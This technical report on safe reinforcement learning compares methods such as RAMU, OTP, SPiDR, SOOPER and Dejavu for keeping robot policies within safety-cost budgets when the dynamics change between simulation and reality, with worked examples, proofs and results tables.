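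Two versions of the problem have different best actions but produce identical training data, so every algorithm has to guess which action is better. With episodes of three steps, $\rho = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, a wrong guess loses 0.07 reward per episode in the worst case, however long training lasts. The result also holds if the nominal dynamics do reach the bad state, but with a probability that shrinks exponentially with episode length.

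The agent in this example may know that the bad state earns no reward, but it has no experience of getting out. This matters for safe reinforcement learning because a high cost at unfamiliar states can keep a policy away from them, but the policy still won't have learned what to do if a heavier body or a wet road takes it there anyway.

An agent that can start in any state avoids this difficulty because it can try both actions in the bad state. The paper also identifies an exception, in which the agent earns nothing from certain states onward, whatever it does. It then has nothing to learn about acting in those states. The equivalent for cost would be a ditch that the designer marks in advance as permanent, with a future cost of 100.

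He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, quantify this problem with the *supremal visitation ratio*. For each policy, time step and state, they divide how often the policy reaches the state under its worst-case dynamics by how often it does so under the nominal dynamics. The supremal visitation ratio is the highest of these values. If a robot tips past a certain angle in one episode out of 10,000 at its nominal weight, and in one out of ten under the worst-case dynamics, the ratio is at least 1,000. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of training episodes needed for a given accuracy, and both bounds grow in proportion to this ratio.

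They also tested the effect directly on a problem with six states, ten actions and three steps per episode. As they made the nominal environment less likely to reach the states that matter after a change, the learned policy fell further behind the best one. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the unseen-state problem. Because it uses tables and rewards, it shows the effect of missing data but not how a neural network would generalise to states it hasn't seen.

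### When the critic may be right anyway

A network may extrapolate a cost that is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports such a case, with a learned safety critic that overrides actions it rates as risky. On uneven terrain with enlarged disturbances, the critic predicted far more risk one step ahead than it assigned to the states that followed, and the system made unnecessary corrections. Part of the error may come from the nominal model that predicted the next state, rather than from the critic's extrapolation. Still, the case shows that errors under changed dynamics can overstate risk as well as understate it. In a method like RAMU, overestimating cost would reduce reward but not safety.

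Exploration can also supply the missing data. A walking robot that trains in a simulator falls constantly at first, and as long as the buffer keeps those records, the critic has data on falls. In the ditch example, a few early crashes at 1.95 metres might have been enough. The problem is likely to be worst when the data come from a real machine under a cautious policy, because such a policy avoids the states whose costs are most important for the critic to learn. RAMU and OTP are meant for this setting.

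A designer usually knows the cost function and could evaluate it directly at a virtual state. This helps if the hazard has an immediate cost that recorded states lack. It makes no difference in the example, because the cost is 1 per step both on the verge and in the ditch. The gap between 15 and 100 comes from how long the car stays there, which depends on the dynamics.

OTP searches for costly next states by following the slope of the critic, so it has nothing to follow where the critic is flat. The penalty on large perturbations then pulls them towards zero, and the target becomes the ordinary one. If the critic's value falls from 15 at 1.90 metres to 14 at 1.95, the search even moves the virtual car away from the ditch. In tests by Queeney and colleagues, OTP kept 87 per cent of cases within budget, more than RAMU and far more than ordinary safe training, so the critics in those tasks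 must have been informative in many of the places that mattered. But each test changed only one property of the simulated body, such as its torso density, and a new kind of hazard would be a harder test.

### The comparison on a real robot

RAMU fell repeatedly on a real Unitree Go1 robot, which might seem to show this weakness in practice. In that 2025 experiment, As and colleagues trained policies in simulation to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. The cost was 1 whenever a joint entered the outer part of its range, where the legs can collide with each other and make the robot fall. They ran each policy for ten trials on the real robot, using the same command sequences for every method. SPiDR, which trains in many simulators and adds a cost where their predictions differ, completed every trial, while RAMU completed 12 ± 4.8 per cent.

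A critic that undervalues unfamiliar states could produce this result, but so could several other causes. The percentage rule may not have produced anything like the differences between the simulator and the real robot. The policy network may also have reacted badly to states it had never encountered, even if the critic valued them correctly.

The results for ordinary domain randomization suggest that variety in the training data was important. This method has no penalty for disagreement and greatly exceeded the joint-limit budget on the real robot, but it lost about as much reward between simulation and reality as SPiDR did. Training across varied simulators therefore seems to have been enough to keep the robot walking, while SPiDR's penalty kept the joints within limits. This fits As and colleagues' explanation that RAMU was trained in a single nominal environment, but they did not test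 RAMU with domain randomization.

In simulated tests, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on tasks from the benchmark that Queeney and Benosman had used. On the race car, where the training simulator had no tyre forces, only SPiDR met the safety budget. RAMU's percentage changes to the car's movements are unlikely to produce a skid if the simulated car never skids. Its failure therefore seems more likely to come from perturbations that couldn't reach the hazard than from a bad critic, although the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

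A non-exhaustive search found no studies that isolate the critic's role, in RAMU or in any other robust method with neural-network critics. One could test this in a simulator without much difficulty by training RAMU as usual, then training it again with simulated future costs in place of the critic's values at virtual states. If only the second version stayed within budget under changed dynamics, the critic's extrapolation would be the cause of the first version's failure. If both failed, the likely cause would be the perturbation rule or the policy's lack of training in those states.

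### Checking a trained critic

Without such an experiment, a designer can still look for warning signs. The easiest check is to measure the distance from each virtual state to the nearest state in the buffer, after dividing each coordinate by its typical change per step. For comparison, the designer can hold back some recorded episodes and measure how far their states lie from the rest. Virtual states that lie much further away than the held-back states are suspect. A short distance is less informative. In the example, the virtual position at 1.948 metres is in the ditch, although it is only 2.8 centimetres from a recorded one.

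Another check is to train several cost critics from different initial parameters and compare their values at virtual states. If the values agree at recorded positions but are 3, 11, 15, 24 and 60 at 1.972 metres, the data do not determine the value there. In the case of the unnecessary corrections on uneven terrain, the false alarms coincided with spikes in a similar measure of uncertainty. However, networks with the same design and data may all extend the same flat pattern, so agreement does not prove the values are right.

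If a simulator can start from a virtual state, the most direct check is to run the policy from there, add up the discounted costs and compare the total with the critic's prediction. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 500 steps carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight. In the example, the simulation would return nearly 100 against a prediction of 15. Even a nominal simulator can expose errors in a worst-case critic such as OTP's. The nominal model belongs to the uncertainty set, so a prediction clearly below the nominal cost must be wrong. A prediction above it could still be too low for the worst case.

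Simulators that can start only from ordinary initial states allow a rougher version. *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (2026) uses different initial states for training and testing, so the agent has to act in states outside its training data. As and colleagues compared whole episodes, subtracting a policy's cost in the training simulators from its cost in the test simulator. In every task, the training cost underestimated the test cost by more with domain randomization than with SPiDR. Such a comparison can also reveal hazards that the perturbations never reach, if the test simulator contains them.

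### Conservative cost critics

If the checks show that the critic's values are too low, one remedy is to raise them deliberately wherever data are missing. The best-known method of this type, Conservative Q-Learning, comes from offline reinforcement learning. It lowers the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simplified loss function for it. With the sign reversed for cost, the loss is

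$$\mathcal L(Q_c)=\mathcal L_{\text{Bellman}}(Q_c)+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q_c(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim b}[Q_c(s,a)]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{Bellman}}$ is the usual squared error, $b$ is a broad distribution of actions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Minimising the extra term lowers the cost of recorded actions and raises the cost of the others.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a cost version with a soft minimum over actions, but the sign in its formula needs correcting. The formula subtracts $\log\sum_a e^{-Q_c(s,a)}$, and minimising that expression would lower the cost of every action. With a plus sign, the term does what the survey describes.

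Either version would do little for the car, because both average only over recorded states. They raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions on the road but leave the estimates for the ditch unchanged. They would even lower the estimated cost of the swerve, because it is a recorded action.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) comes closer to what RAMU needs. It trains a cost critic whose average value over unsafe and unfamiliar state–action pairs must be at least a chosen threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average, high values at known unsafe states can offset low values at unfamiliar ones. If half the pairs are known crashes with a value of 100 and half are unfamiliar with a value of 15, the average is 57.5, which meets a threshold of 50 without raising the unfamiliar pairs' values.

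RAMU could instead apply a minimum to each virtual next state separately. One untested possibility is to add the term

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[w(\tilde s')\,\max\big(0,\;m-Q_c(\tilde s',a')\big)\big]$$

to the cost critic's loss. Here $m$ is a minimum cost for unfamiliar states, and $w$ rises from 0 to 1 with the distance from the buffer or the disagreement between critics. If this raised the two values in the ditch to 60, the target for the swerve would rise from 14.9 to 45.6. That is still below the correct 72.9, but it is high enough to discourage swerving.

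The drawback is that $w$ measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. If the ground beyond 1.94 metres were flat grass, the same term would raise the target just as much, and the car would give up speed without becoming any safer. If $w$ were too sensitive, it would raise all five values and the target would be 59.4. The term's strength also has to be chosen carefully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical range of 1 to 10 for $\alpha$ in Conservative Q-Learning, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that the right value can vary by orders of magnitude. The survey adds that too high a value makes the policy copy the behaviour in the data at most states. That may be acceptable in offline learning if the data come from a good policy, but behaviour that was safe on a dry road may not be safe on a wet one.

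A milder option is to train two or more cost critics and use the highest value at each virtual state. This needs no minimum and no measure of distance, but it works only where the critics disagree.

None of these changes helps with the ditch at 2.10 metres, because no virtual state lands there. To cover the ditch, the designer needs next states from a source that can reach it, such as a simulator with an icy road. If the simulator can also start episodes in the ditch, the buffer will contain real costs for those states, and the policy can practise getting out if escape is possible.

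## Penalising disagreement between simulators

When the ditch was 2.10 metres from the centre of the lane, even a perfect critic did not help, because none of the virtual cars reached it. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", can still discourage the swerve. It runs every step in several simulators with different physical parameters and adds a penalty wherever their next states differ.

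Suppose five simulators with different road grip put the car at five positions between 1.84 and 1.97 metres after a swerve. The method adds a penalty to the swerve's cost because the simulators disagree about where it ends. The penalty doesn't depend on whether any of those positions is in the ditch, or on the critic's values for them. It would be the same if there were flat grass beyond the line, so the method relies on disagreement being a good enough sign of danger.

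### From simulated cost to real cost

As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost. Let $p^*$ be the real dynamics, $\hat p$ the dynamics of one simulator, and $V(s)$ the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onward when policy $\pi$ runs in the real environment. By the Bellman equation, the average cost of a step from $s$ is $V(s)$ minus $\gamma$ times the average of $V$ at the real next state. If the policy runs in the simulator and these differences are added up over time, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

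$$J_{p^*,c}(\pi)-J_{\hat p,c}(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim p^*}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p}[V(s')]\Big)\Big].$$

The gap between real and simulated cost is therefore a sum over the steps of the simulated run. Each term compares the future cost from the state the robot would have reached in reality with the future cost from the state it reached in the simulator.

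The next step assumes that $V$ is smooth, so that moving the robot a distance $d$ changes its future cost by at most $L\,d$ for some constant $L$. Each difference is then at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the two next-state distributions. Averaged over simulators $\hat p_\xi$ with parameters $\xi$ drawn from $\mu$, the bound becomes

$$J_{p^*,c}(\pi)\le\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{\hat p_\xi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma L\,W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

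For example, if $L=20$ and the simulator's predicted next state is off by 0.01 on every step, each step adds about 0.2 to the error, and the discounted total is at most 20 higher than in simulation.

The bound can be used to train safely by adding to the cost of every step a penalty that is at least $\gamma L\,W$ for every simulator in the range. By the safety theorem, any policy whose average penalised cost is within the budget then also meets the budget in reality, even if the policy isn't optimal. This is because the penalised cost is at least as large as the right-hand side of the bound.

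(The published penalty has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the sum over time already includes. The theorem still holds, since a larger penalty is only more cautious, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty is 100 times larger than it needs to be.)

The smoothness assumption is strong near a hazard. In the ditch example, future cost jumps from 15 to 100 at the edge, so no finite $L$ works. A little randomness in the car's motion would turn the jump into a steep slope, but $L$ would then be very large, and the same $L$ applies to the whole state space.

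### What the algorithm computes

Nobody can calculate this penalty from simulated data, because both $W$ and $L$ depend on the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with $\lambda\,v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer tunes and

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulator settings from $\mu$ to run the policy in, and $n$ further settings for each of them.
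2. Let the policy choose an action in each running simulator, and compute the next state there.
3. Compute the next state in the $n$ other simulators too, from the same state and action. Use these next states only for the variance.
4. Record the reward as usual, but record $c+\lambda v$ in place of the cost.
5. Train on these records with any algorithm for constrained problems.

Only the third and fourth steps differ from ordinary domain randomization. No adversary searches for a worst case, and the critic receives only states that some simulator visited. In the swerve example, the variance of the five positions is about 0.0022 square metres, so $\lambda=450$ would add a cost of 1 to that step.

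### The gap between theorem and algorithm

The theorem covers a penalty at least as large as the true mismatch requires. To connect this to the variance, As and colleagues prove a second result, which has the form

$$\max_\xi W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)\le C_1v+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n$$

with high probability. It assumes that both the real dynamics and every individual simulator are within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the mixture of all the simulators.

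This assumption excludes the most important case, where reality can produce a next state that has zero probability under the mixture. The divergence is then infinite, so the result doesn't cover a skid that none of the simulators can reproduce. It also doesn't cover many ordinary robot simulators. If the simulators are deterministic and the mass varies continuously, each one puts all its probability on a single next state, which usually has zero probability under the mixture.

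The bound is also too loose to be useful with small ensembles. The proof assumes a finite number of states, and the error terms grow with that number. With only two states, eight simulators and 95 per cent confidence, one of these terms alone is about 2.5 times the largest possible distance between states. The mismatch cannot exceed that distance, so the bound gives no information.

A large enough $\lambda$ would cover all the terms, because the result also assumes a minimum spread among the predictions. But the theory gives no practical way to find that $\lambda$.

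Variance also scales with the square of distance. If simulators differ by 1 centimetre instead of 10, the mismatch may be ten times smaller, but the variance is 100 times smaller. A $\lambda$ that suits large disagreements is then too low for small ones. Using the standard deviation instead would avoid this. The formula also adds the variances of angles, speeds and positions directly, so coordinates with large numerical values dominate unless the designer rescales them.

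### The penalty in the three-state example

The three-state problem from As and colleagues, in which domain randomization picks the unsafe action 1, is small enough to check the penalty by hand. The calculation here is this report's own, because they don't apply SPiDR to that problem.

The states are numbered 0, 1 and 2. From state 0, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 in every simulator and to state 2 otherwise, so the variance of the next state is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. For action 2, the probability is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Action 2, the safe action, therefore gets the larger penalty. Both variances are zero after the first step, because the agent then stays in the same state.

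The penalised costs are $5.4+0.24\lambda$ for action 1 and $4.5+0.25\lambda$ for action 2, against a budget of 5.4. Any positive $\lambda$ rules out always choosing action 1, but the agent can still mix the two actions, and it will choose action 1 as often as the budget allows:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of action 1 | Real cost (budget 5.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 6.06 |
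| 2 | 0.45 | 5.81 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.56 |
| 3.6 | 0 | 5.40 |
| Above 3.6 | No feasible policy | – |

Only $\lambda=3.6$ is both feasible and safe, but it doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. The true mismatch requires a penalty of $0.9\times10\times0.1=0.9$ on both actions, and $\lambda=3.6$ gives action 1 a penalty of only $3.6\times0.24\approx0.86$. Raising $\lambda$ to 3.75 would meet the condition for action 1, but no policy would then be feasible. The exact penalty of 0.9 on both actions would have worked. The published formula has an extra factor, which raises the penalty to 9 and rules out both actions.

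The simulators in this example all use the same probabilities, so they don't disagree. The variance comes entirely from each simulator drawing its own random outcome. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the same effect in learned models, where the variance of sampled predictions combines the randomness within each model with the differences between models.

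A designer could remove the first part by averaging several draws from each simulator before comparing them. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does something similar with a learned model, taking the variance across five mean predictions. In the three-state example, however, averaging would reduce the penalty to zero, and SPiDR would choose action 1, as domain randomization does. No measure of disagreement can detect an error that all the simulators share.

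### Results in simulation and on real robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In five of the tasks, the test changed physical parameters that had stayed fixed in training. For the cart-pole, training varied the motor's strength, and the test also varied the pole's length. For the quadruped, training varied two of the leg motors' gears, and the test also changed torso density, friction and a third gear. In the sixth task, the race car, the test added tyre forces that the training simulator lacked.

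SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, whereas domain randomization failed to in any of them. SPiDR's reward was close to the best achievable in several tasks, including the race car. The race car result is the most informative because the car's test dynamics probably lie outside the theory's assumptions.

Penalising disagreement about motor strength also protects against a longer pole, probably because different physical errors do most damage in the same states. When As and colleagues mapped the variance for the cart-pole, it rose with the force of the action and, for any non-zero force, peaked when the pole was nearly upright. The pole is unstable in that position, so a small error of any kind can tip it over. The penalty therefore favours policies that use gentle actions there. This wouldn't help with a hazard unrelated to instability, such as a pit in the floor.

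They also compared the average penalty with the gap between training and test cost. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only slightly for the simulated humanoid. This supports the method for the policies they trained, but the penalty could still be too small in individual states, since the comparison used averages.

On three of the tasks, As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators. With eight or more, every task stayed within budget, and larger ensembles had little effect on reward. With one simulator there is no variance, so the method reduces to domain randomization.

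SPiDR also worked on a cart-pole task where the policy received only small greyscale images. The penalty still used the simulator's true state, which is available during training. Training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

The hardware tests used policies trained entirely in simulation. In one test, a fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. Collisions at higher speeds counted more heavily toward the safety limit. Over five trials per policy, SPiDR stayed within this limit on the real car, unlike domain randomization. SPiDR also earned more reward. The domain-randomized policies often overshot the goal, and SPiDR avoided this by driving more slowly.

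On the Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten trials per policy, SPiDR kept the joints within their budget and domain randomization did not. The same pattern held when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, PPO.

*RobustRLlib*, which shares one author with the SPiDR paper, also tests a PPO version of SPiDR on a task where a Franka robot arm opens a drawer. SPiDR and domain randomization both reached 99.6 per cent of the performance scale, but SPiDR kept the arm's joints within budget in 84 per cent of episodes and domain randomization in none. This comparison overstates the value of the penalty, because the domain-randomized policy appears to have trained without any cost constraint.

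### Tuning the constant on the real system

The value of $\lambda$ varies greatly between tasks. On one cart-pole task, 0.6 kept the cost within budget for all the ranges of motor strength that As and colleagues tried. On the real race car they used 45. Their procedure for finding it has three steps:

1. Measure the typical size of $v$ during training in simulation.
2. Choose a range of $\lambda$ in which $\lambda v$ is about as large as the cost of an unsafe step, which is usually 1.
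3. Run policies on the real system, starting with the largest $\lambda$, and lower it until the real cost is close to the budget.

The second step gives a very cautious starting point. A penalty of 1 on every step adds up to a discounted total of 100 when $\gamma=0.99$, so a discounted budget of 10 limits the policy to at most a tenth of the typical variance. If no policy can meet this limit, the problem is infeasible and the designer has to lower $\lambda$ before any real trial.

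The third step uses real data, which complicates the claim that SPiDR is safe "zero-shot", meaning without any trials on the real system. As and colleagues argue that the first policy is already safe if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, and that the later trials only improve performance. This is reasonable, but choosing a large enough value requires prior knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. The later trials also carry some risk, because the designer finds out that $\lambda$ is too low when the robot exceeds its budget. For the race car, As and colleagues tested values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the real vehicle and highlight 45 as safe and effective. A designer who can't run such trials would have to keep the cautious value and accept a slower robot.

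### Stricter budgets and wider ranges

SPiDR's penalty varies between states, so it can discourage a sharp turn at high speed, where the simulators disagree, and add almost nothing to the cost of driving straight. A constant penalty of $k$ on every step would raise the discounted cost by $k/(1-\gamma)$. Lowering the budget by that amount would have the same effect and be simpler.

As and colleagues tried two stricter budgets on the real race car, 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the original budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm didn't find a policy that met the budget even in simulation, and they note that such algorithms often have difficulty with a zero budget. The experiment shows a practical limit of tightening the budget, at least with this algorithm, though another margin might have worked. In the three-state example, a stricter budget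 was enough, because the mismatch is the same for both actions.

Widening the range of simulators could not replace the penalty either, as the failed attempt with the race car's throttle showed. A wider range changes the average cost, but the constraint still applies only to that average.

### Penalties from learned models

The idea of penalising disagreement came from offline reinforcement learning, where the models are neural networks fitted to a fixed dataset. *MOPO* (2020) trains several networks, each of which predicts a next state and a level of noise. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a user-chosen constant times the highest noise level any network predicts. This doesn't directly measure disagreement, because the penalty would be small even if the networks predicted different next states, as long as they all predicted little noise.

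*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares this penalty with several others, including the largest difference between any two mean predictions. It points out that they are all stand-ins for the true model error, which can't be measured without access to the real dynamics. SPiDR also relies on a stand-in for this error.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) replaces the explicit penalty with risk aversion. Its method, 1R2R, draws several candidate next states from a learned ensemble and uses a risk measure such as CVaR to make those with low critic values more likely to be picked. It then picks one and adds it to the training data. The reweighting resembles RAMU's, but 1R2R has no separate safety cost.

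They also show what this kind of risk aversion penalises. Suppose each model has noise with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the models' mean predictions differ with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and the critic's value changes with slope $K$. The value at a sampled next state then has standard deviation

$$|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

Noise of 3 with disagreement of 4 gets the same penalty as noise of 5 with no disagreement. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that ensembles often confuse the two.

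Rigter and colleagues mix the two kinds of risk deliberately, because they want to avoid both. In one test, a currency-exchange task with a random exchange rate, risk aversion raised the average result in the worst tenth of runs from 31.4 to 64.0 but lowered the average over all runs from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with only one model, where disagreement is impossible, still scored 61.3 in the worst tenth, so nearly all the benefit on this task came from avoiding ordinary randomness. On deterministic robot tasks, removing either the ensemble or the risk aversion made training break down on some datasets.

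Where the critic is flat, its slope $K$ is zero and risk aversion adds nothing, which is why RAMU failed to account for the ditch. SPiDR's penalty does not include $K$, so it still works in flat regions, but it also penalises disagreement that has no effect on future cost.

| Penalty | Counts ordinary randomness | Counts disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predicted noise, as in *MOPO* | Yes | Only indirectly |
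| Largest difference between mean predictions | No | Yes |
| Risk aversion over sampled next states, as in 1R2R | Yes | Yes, where the critic's value varies |
| Variance of sampled next states, as in SPiDR | Yes | Yes, everywhere |

Disagreement in a learned ensemble shrinks as nominal data accumulate, but disagreement between SPiDR's simulators persists with more training because the designer made them different.

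Both kinds of penalty need scaling to the task. *UNIQ* (2026), an offline method that applies its penalty to critic values, sets the scale from observed errors using a statistical technique called conformal calibration. With a small amount of real data, SPiDR's designer could do something similar by comparing the simulators' predictions with recorded real steps and raising $\lambda$ until the penalty covered most of the errors.

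### Using real data after training

Two methods from 2026 add real data more systematically than SPiDR's third tuning step. The first, SOOPER (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*), starts with a cautious policy, which could come from a method like SPiDR, and improves on it while the robot operates. Meanwhile, it learns a model of the real dynamics and adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty.

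Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action; otherwise the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the robot can take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 but not one with a cost of 7. The second action may become acceptable as data accumulate and the uncertainty falls, whereas SPiDR's penalty stays the same however long the robot operates.

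Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within budget throughout learning with high probability. Their proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If SPiDR supplies the cautious policy, the first assumption again depends on a well-chosen $\lambda$.

The second method, Dejavu, from Tangri and Calliess, doesn't change training but checks each new policy before it runs. It takes data from a safe policy already in operation, gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often, and calculates an upper limit on the new policy's real cost. The new policy replaces the old one only if this limit is within budget. An inaccurate simulator makes the check slower to pass but doesn't weaken its guarantee.

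In their experiments on three simulated tasks, both methods stayed safe, but SPiDR earned less reward than Dejavu, even though they had tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each test environment. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but it had up to 10 million steps of data from the test environment on two tasks and 1 million on the third, while SPiDR used none for training. The two methods can also be combined, using SPiDR to generate policies and Dejavu to choose which to deploy.

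## Testing a policy under changed dynamics

A designer without the real-world data that Dejavu needs can run the finished policy in simulators whose physics differ from the training simulator's, and measure how often it exceeds its budget. A useful test takes six steps:

1. Before training, fix the budget, decide whether it applies to the discounted or the per-episode cost, and set the share of episodes that may exceed it.
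2. List the physical properties that could differ at deployment and choose a range for each, using measurements from the real system where possible.
3. Pick test values inside the training range, at its edge and beyond it, and add at least one effect that training lacked altogether.
4. Keep some of these settings out of all tuning.
5. Train several policies from different random seeds, and run each of them many times at every setting.
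6. For each setting, report the average reward, the average cost, the share of policies whose average cost is within budget, and the share of episodes that exceed it.

The drawer-opening task in *RobustRLlib* shows how to test a policy outside its training range. Training varied the cabinet's mass between 0.8 and 1.2 times its nominal value, and the tests used 0.6 and 1.4. Training also delayed the arm's commands by up to two control steps, and the tests delayed them by three or four. For another robot, *RobustRLlib* tested delays shorter and longer than the real execution delay of 83 milliseconds, which was taken from hardware logs.

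The sixth step is to report results at each setting, because a designer can't decide what to do next from an overall average. If 80 per cent of test cases are within budget, every policy might be failing at the fifth of settings with the heaviest loads, and limiting the robot's load would solve the problem. Or one policy in five might be failing at every setting, and the designer would only have to discard those policies.

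### The Real-World RL Suite study

The papers that introduced RAMU and OTP share one experiment. It uses the Real-World RL Suite, a public set of simulated control tasks with built-in safety costs and adjustable physics. Queeney and Benosman designed the experiment, and Queeney and colleagues repeated the design with OTP added. There are five tasks on three simulated bodies:

| Body | Tasks | A step costs 1 when | Property changed in tests | Nominal value | Test range |
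| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | Swing the pole up | The cart leaves a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Two-legged walker | Walk, run | A joint moves too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Quadruped | Walk, run | A joint angle is too large | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

Each method trained for one million steps per task with five random seeds, which gave 25 policies per method. Each policy then ran for ten episodes of 1,000 steps at every test setting, with a budget of 100. All the methods updated the policy with CRPO, the switching rule, so they differed only in how they made training robust.

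The Suite lets the designer choose how strictly to define an unsafe step. Queeney and Benosman tried four levels for each task and picked the strictest one at which ordinary safe learning still matched the reward of unconstrained learning. For the two running tasks, they picked the level at which it came closest. The safety constraint therefore reduced reward only slightly in the nominal environment, which probably made it easier for cautious methods to score well on both measures.

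One version of domain randomization trained on the middle half of the test range, for example torso densities from 750 to 1,250. The other version varied a different property, either the pole's mass or the friction with the ground.

| Method | Test cases within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with equal weights (risk-neutral) | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
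| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary intervening on 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary intervening on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization, tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A test case is one policy at one setting. The last two columns compare each method with ordinary safe learning on the same task and setting, so they don't show whether a policy met its budget. For example, if ordinary safe learning has a cost of 300, a relative cost of 0.51 means a cost of 153, which could still exceed the budget.

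### Reading the results

Ordinary safe learning met its budget 97 per cent of the time during training, but in only 51 per cent of test cases. The drop for OTP was much smaller, from 98 to 87 per cent. Judged only by the training results, the two methods would have looked almost equally safe.

Of RAMU's 29-point gain over ordinary safe learning, 23 points came from perturbing the next states and 6 from the risk-averse weights. The weights matter somewhat more for cost, accounting for a third of the total reduction. With only 25 policies per method, chance could explain part of the 6-point difference. In the extreme case where each policy is either safe at all settings or unsafe at all of them, the standard error of this difference would be about 12 points.

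Queeney and colleagues found OTP's 7-point lead over RAMU statistically significant in a paired t-test. This result should be read with caution, because a policy's results at neighbouring settings are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. OTP did better than RAMU on four of the five tasks, which makes it less likely that the lead was due to luck alone. The two methods' rewards did not differ significantly.

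The more active adversary did about as well as OTP on safety, but it was the only robust method that earned less reward than ordinary safe learning. Its interventions also caused the highest cost during training.

Domain randomization earned the most reward, but it often exceeded the budget at settings outside its training range, especially on the two running tasks. On the cart-pole, training on the wrong property led to more violations than ordinary safe learning did.

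The choice of policy update also affected the results. Queeney and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the methods with a Lagrange multiplier in place of CRPO:

| Method and policy update | Within budget during training | Within budget in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safe learning, CRPO | 97% | 51% |
| Ordinary safe learning, multiplier | 85% | 62% |
| OTP, CRPO | 98% | 87% |
| OTP, multiplier | 91% | 92% |

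Changing the policy update improved ordinary safe learning by 11 points in tests, more than the gap between RAMU and OTP. Most of the improvement came from one task, the walking quadruped. One proposed explanation is that the multiplier's slower reaction let the policy explore more unsafe states during training. That would fit the problem of unseen states, since the critic would have had more experience of unsafe states to learn from. In any case, a comparison between two robust methods is not very informative if they also use different policy updates.

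### What ten episodes can show

A policy counts as safe in this study if its average cost over ten episodes is at most 100, so it can pass even if several of those episodes exceed the budget. The drawer task in *RobustRLlib* instead measures the share of episodes that stay within budget, which is 84 per cent for SPiDR. That number can't be compared with the 80 or 87 per cent in the table above, which are shares of policies at given settings.

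A designer who cares about single episodes needs many more than ten of them. If a policy violates its budget in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A policy that fails one time in five has an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten episodes without a violation. To find the highest violation rate that is still plausible, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for $q$. For ten clean episodes this gives $1-0.05^{1/10}\approx0.26$, so the data rule out only rates above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same approach works when there are some violations:

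| Episodes | Upper limit after no violations | Upper limit after 10% violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12% |

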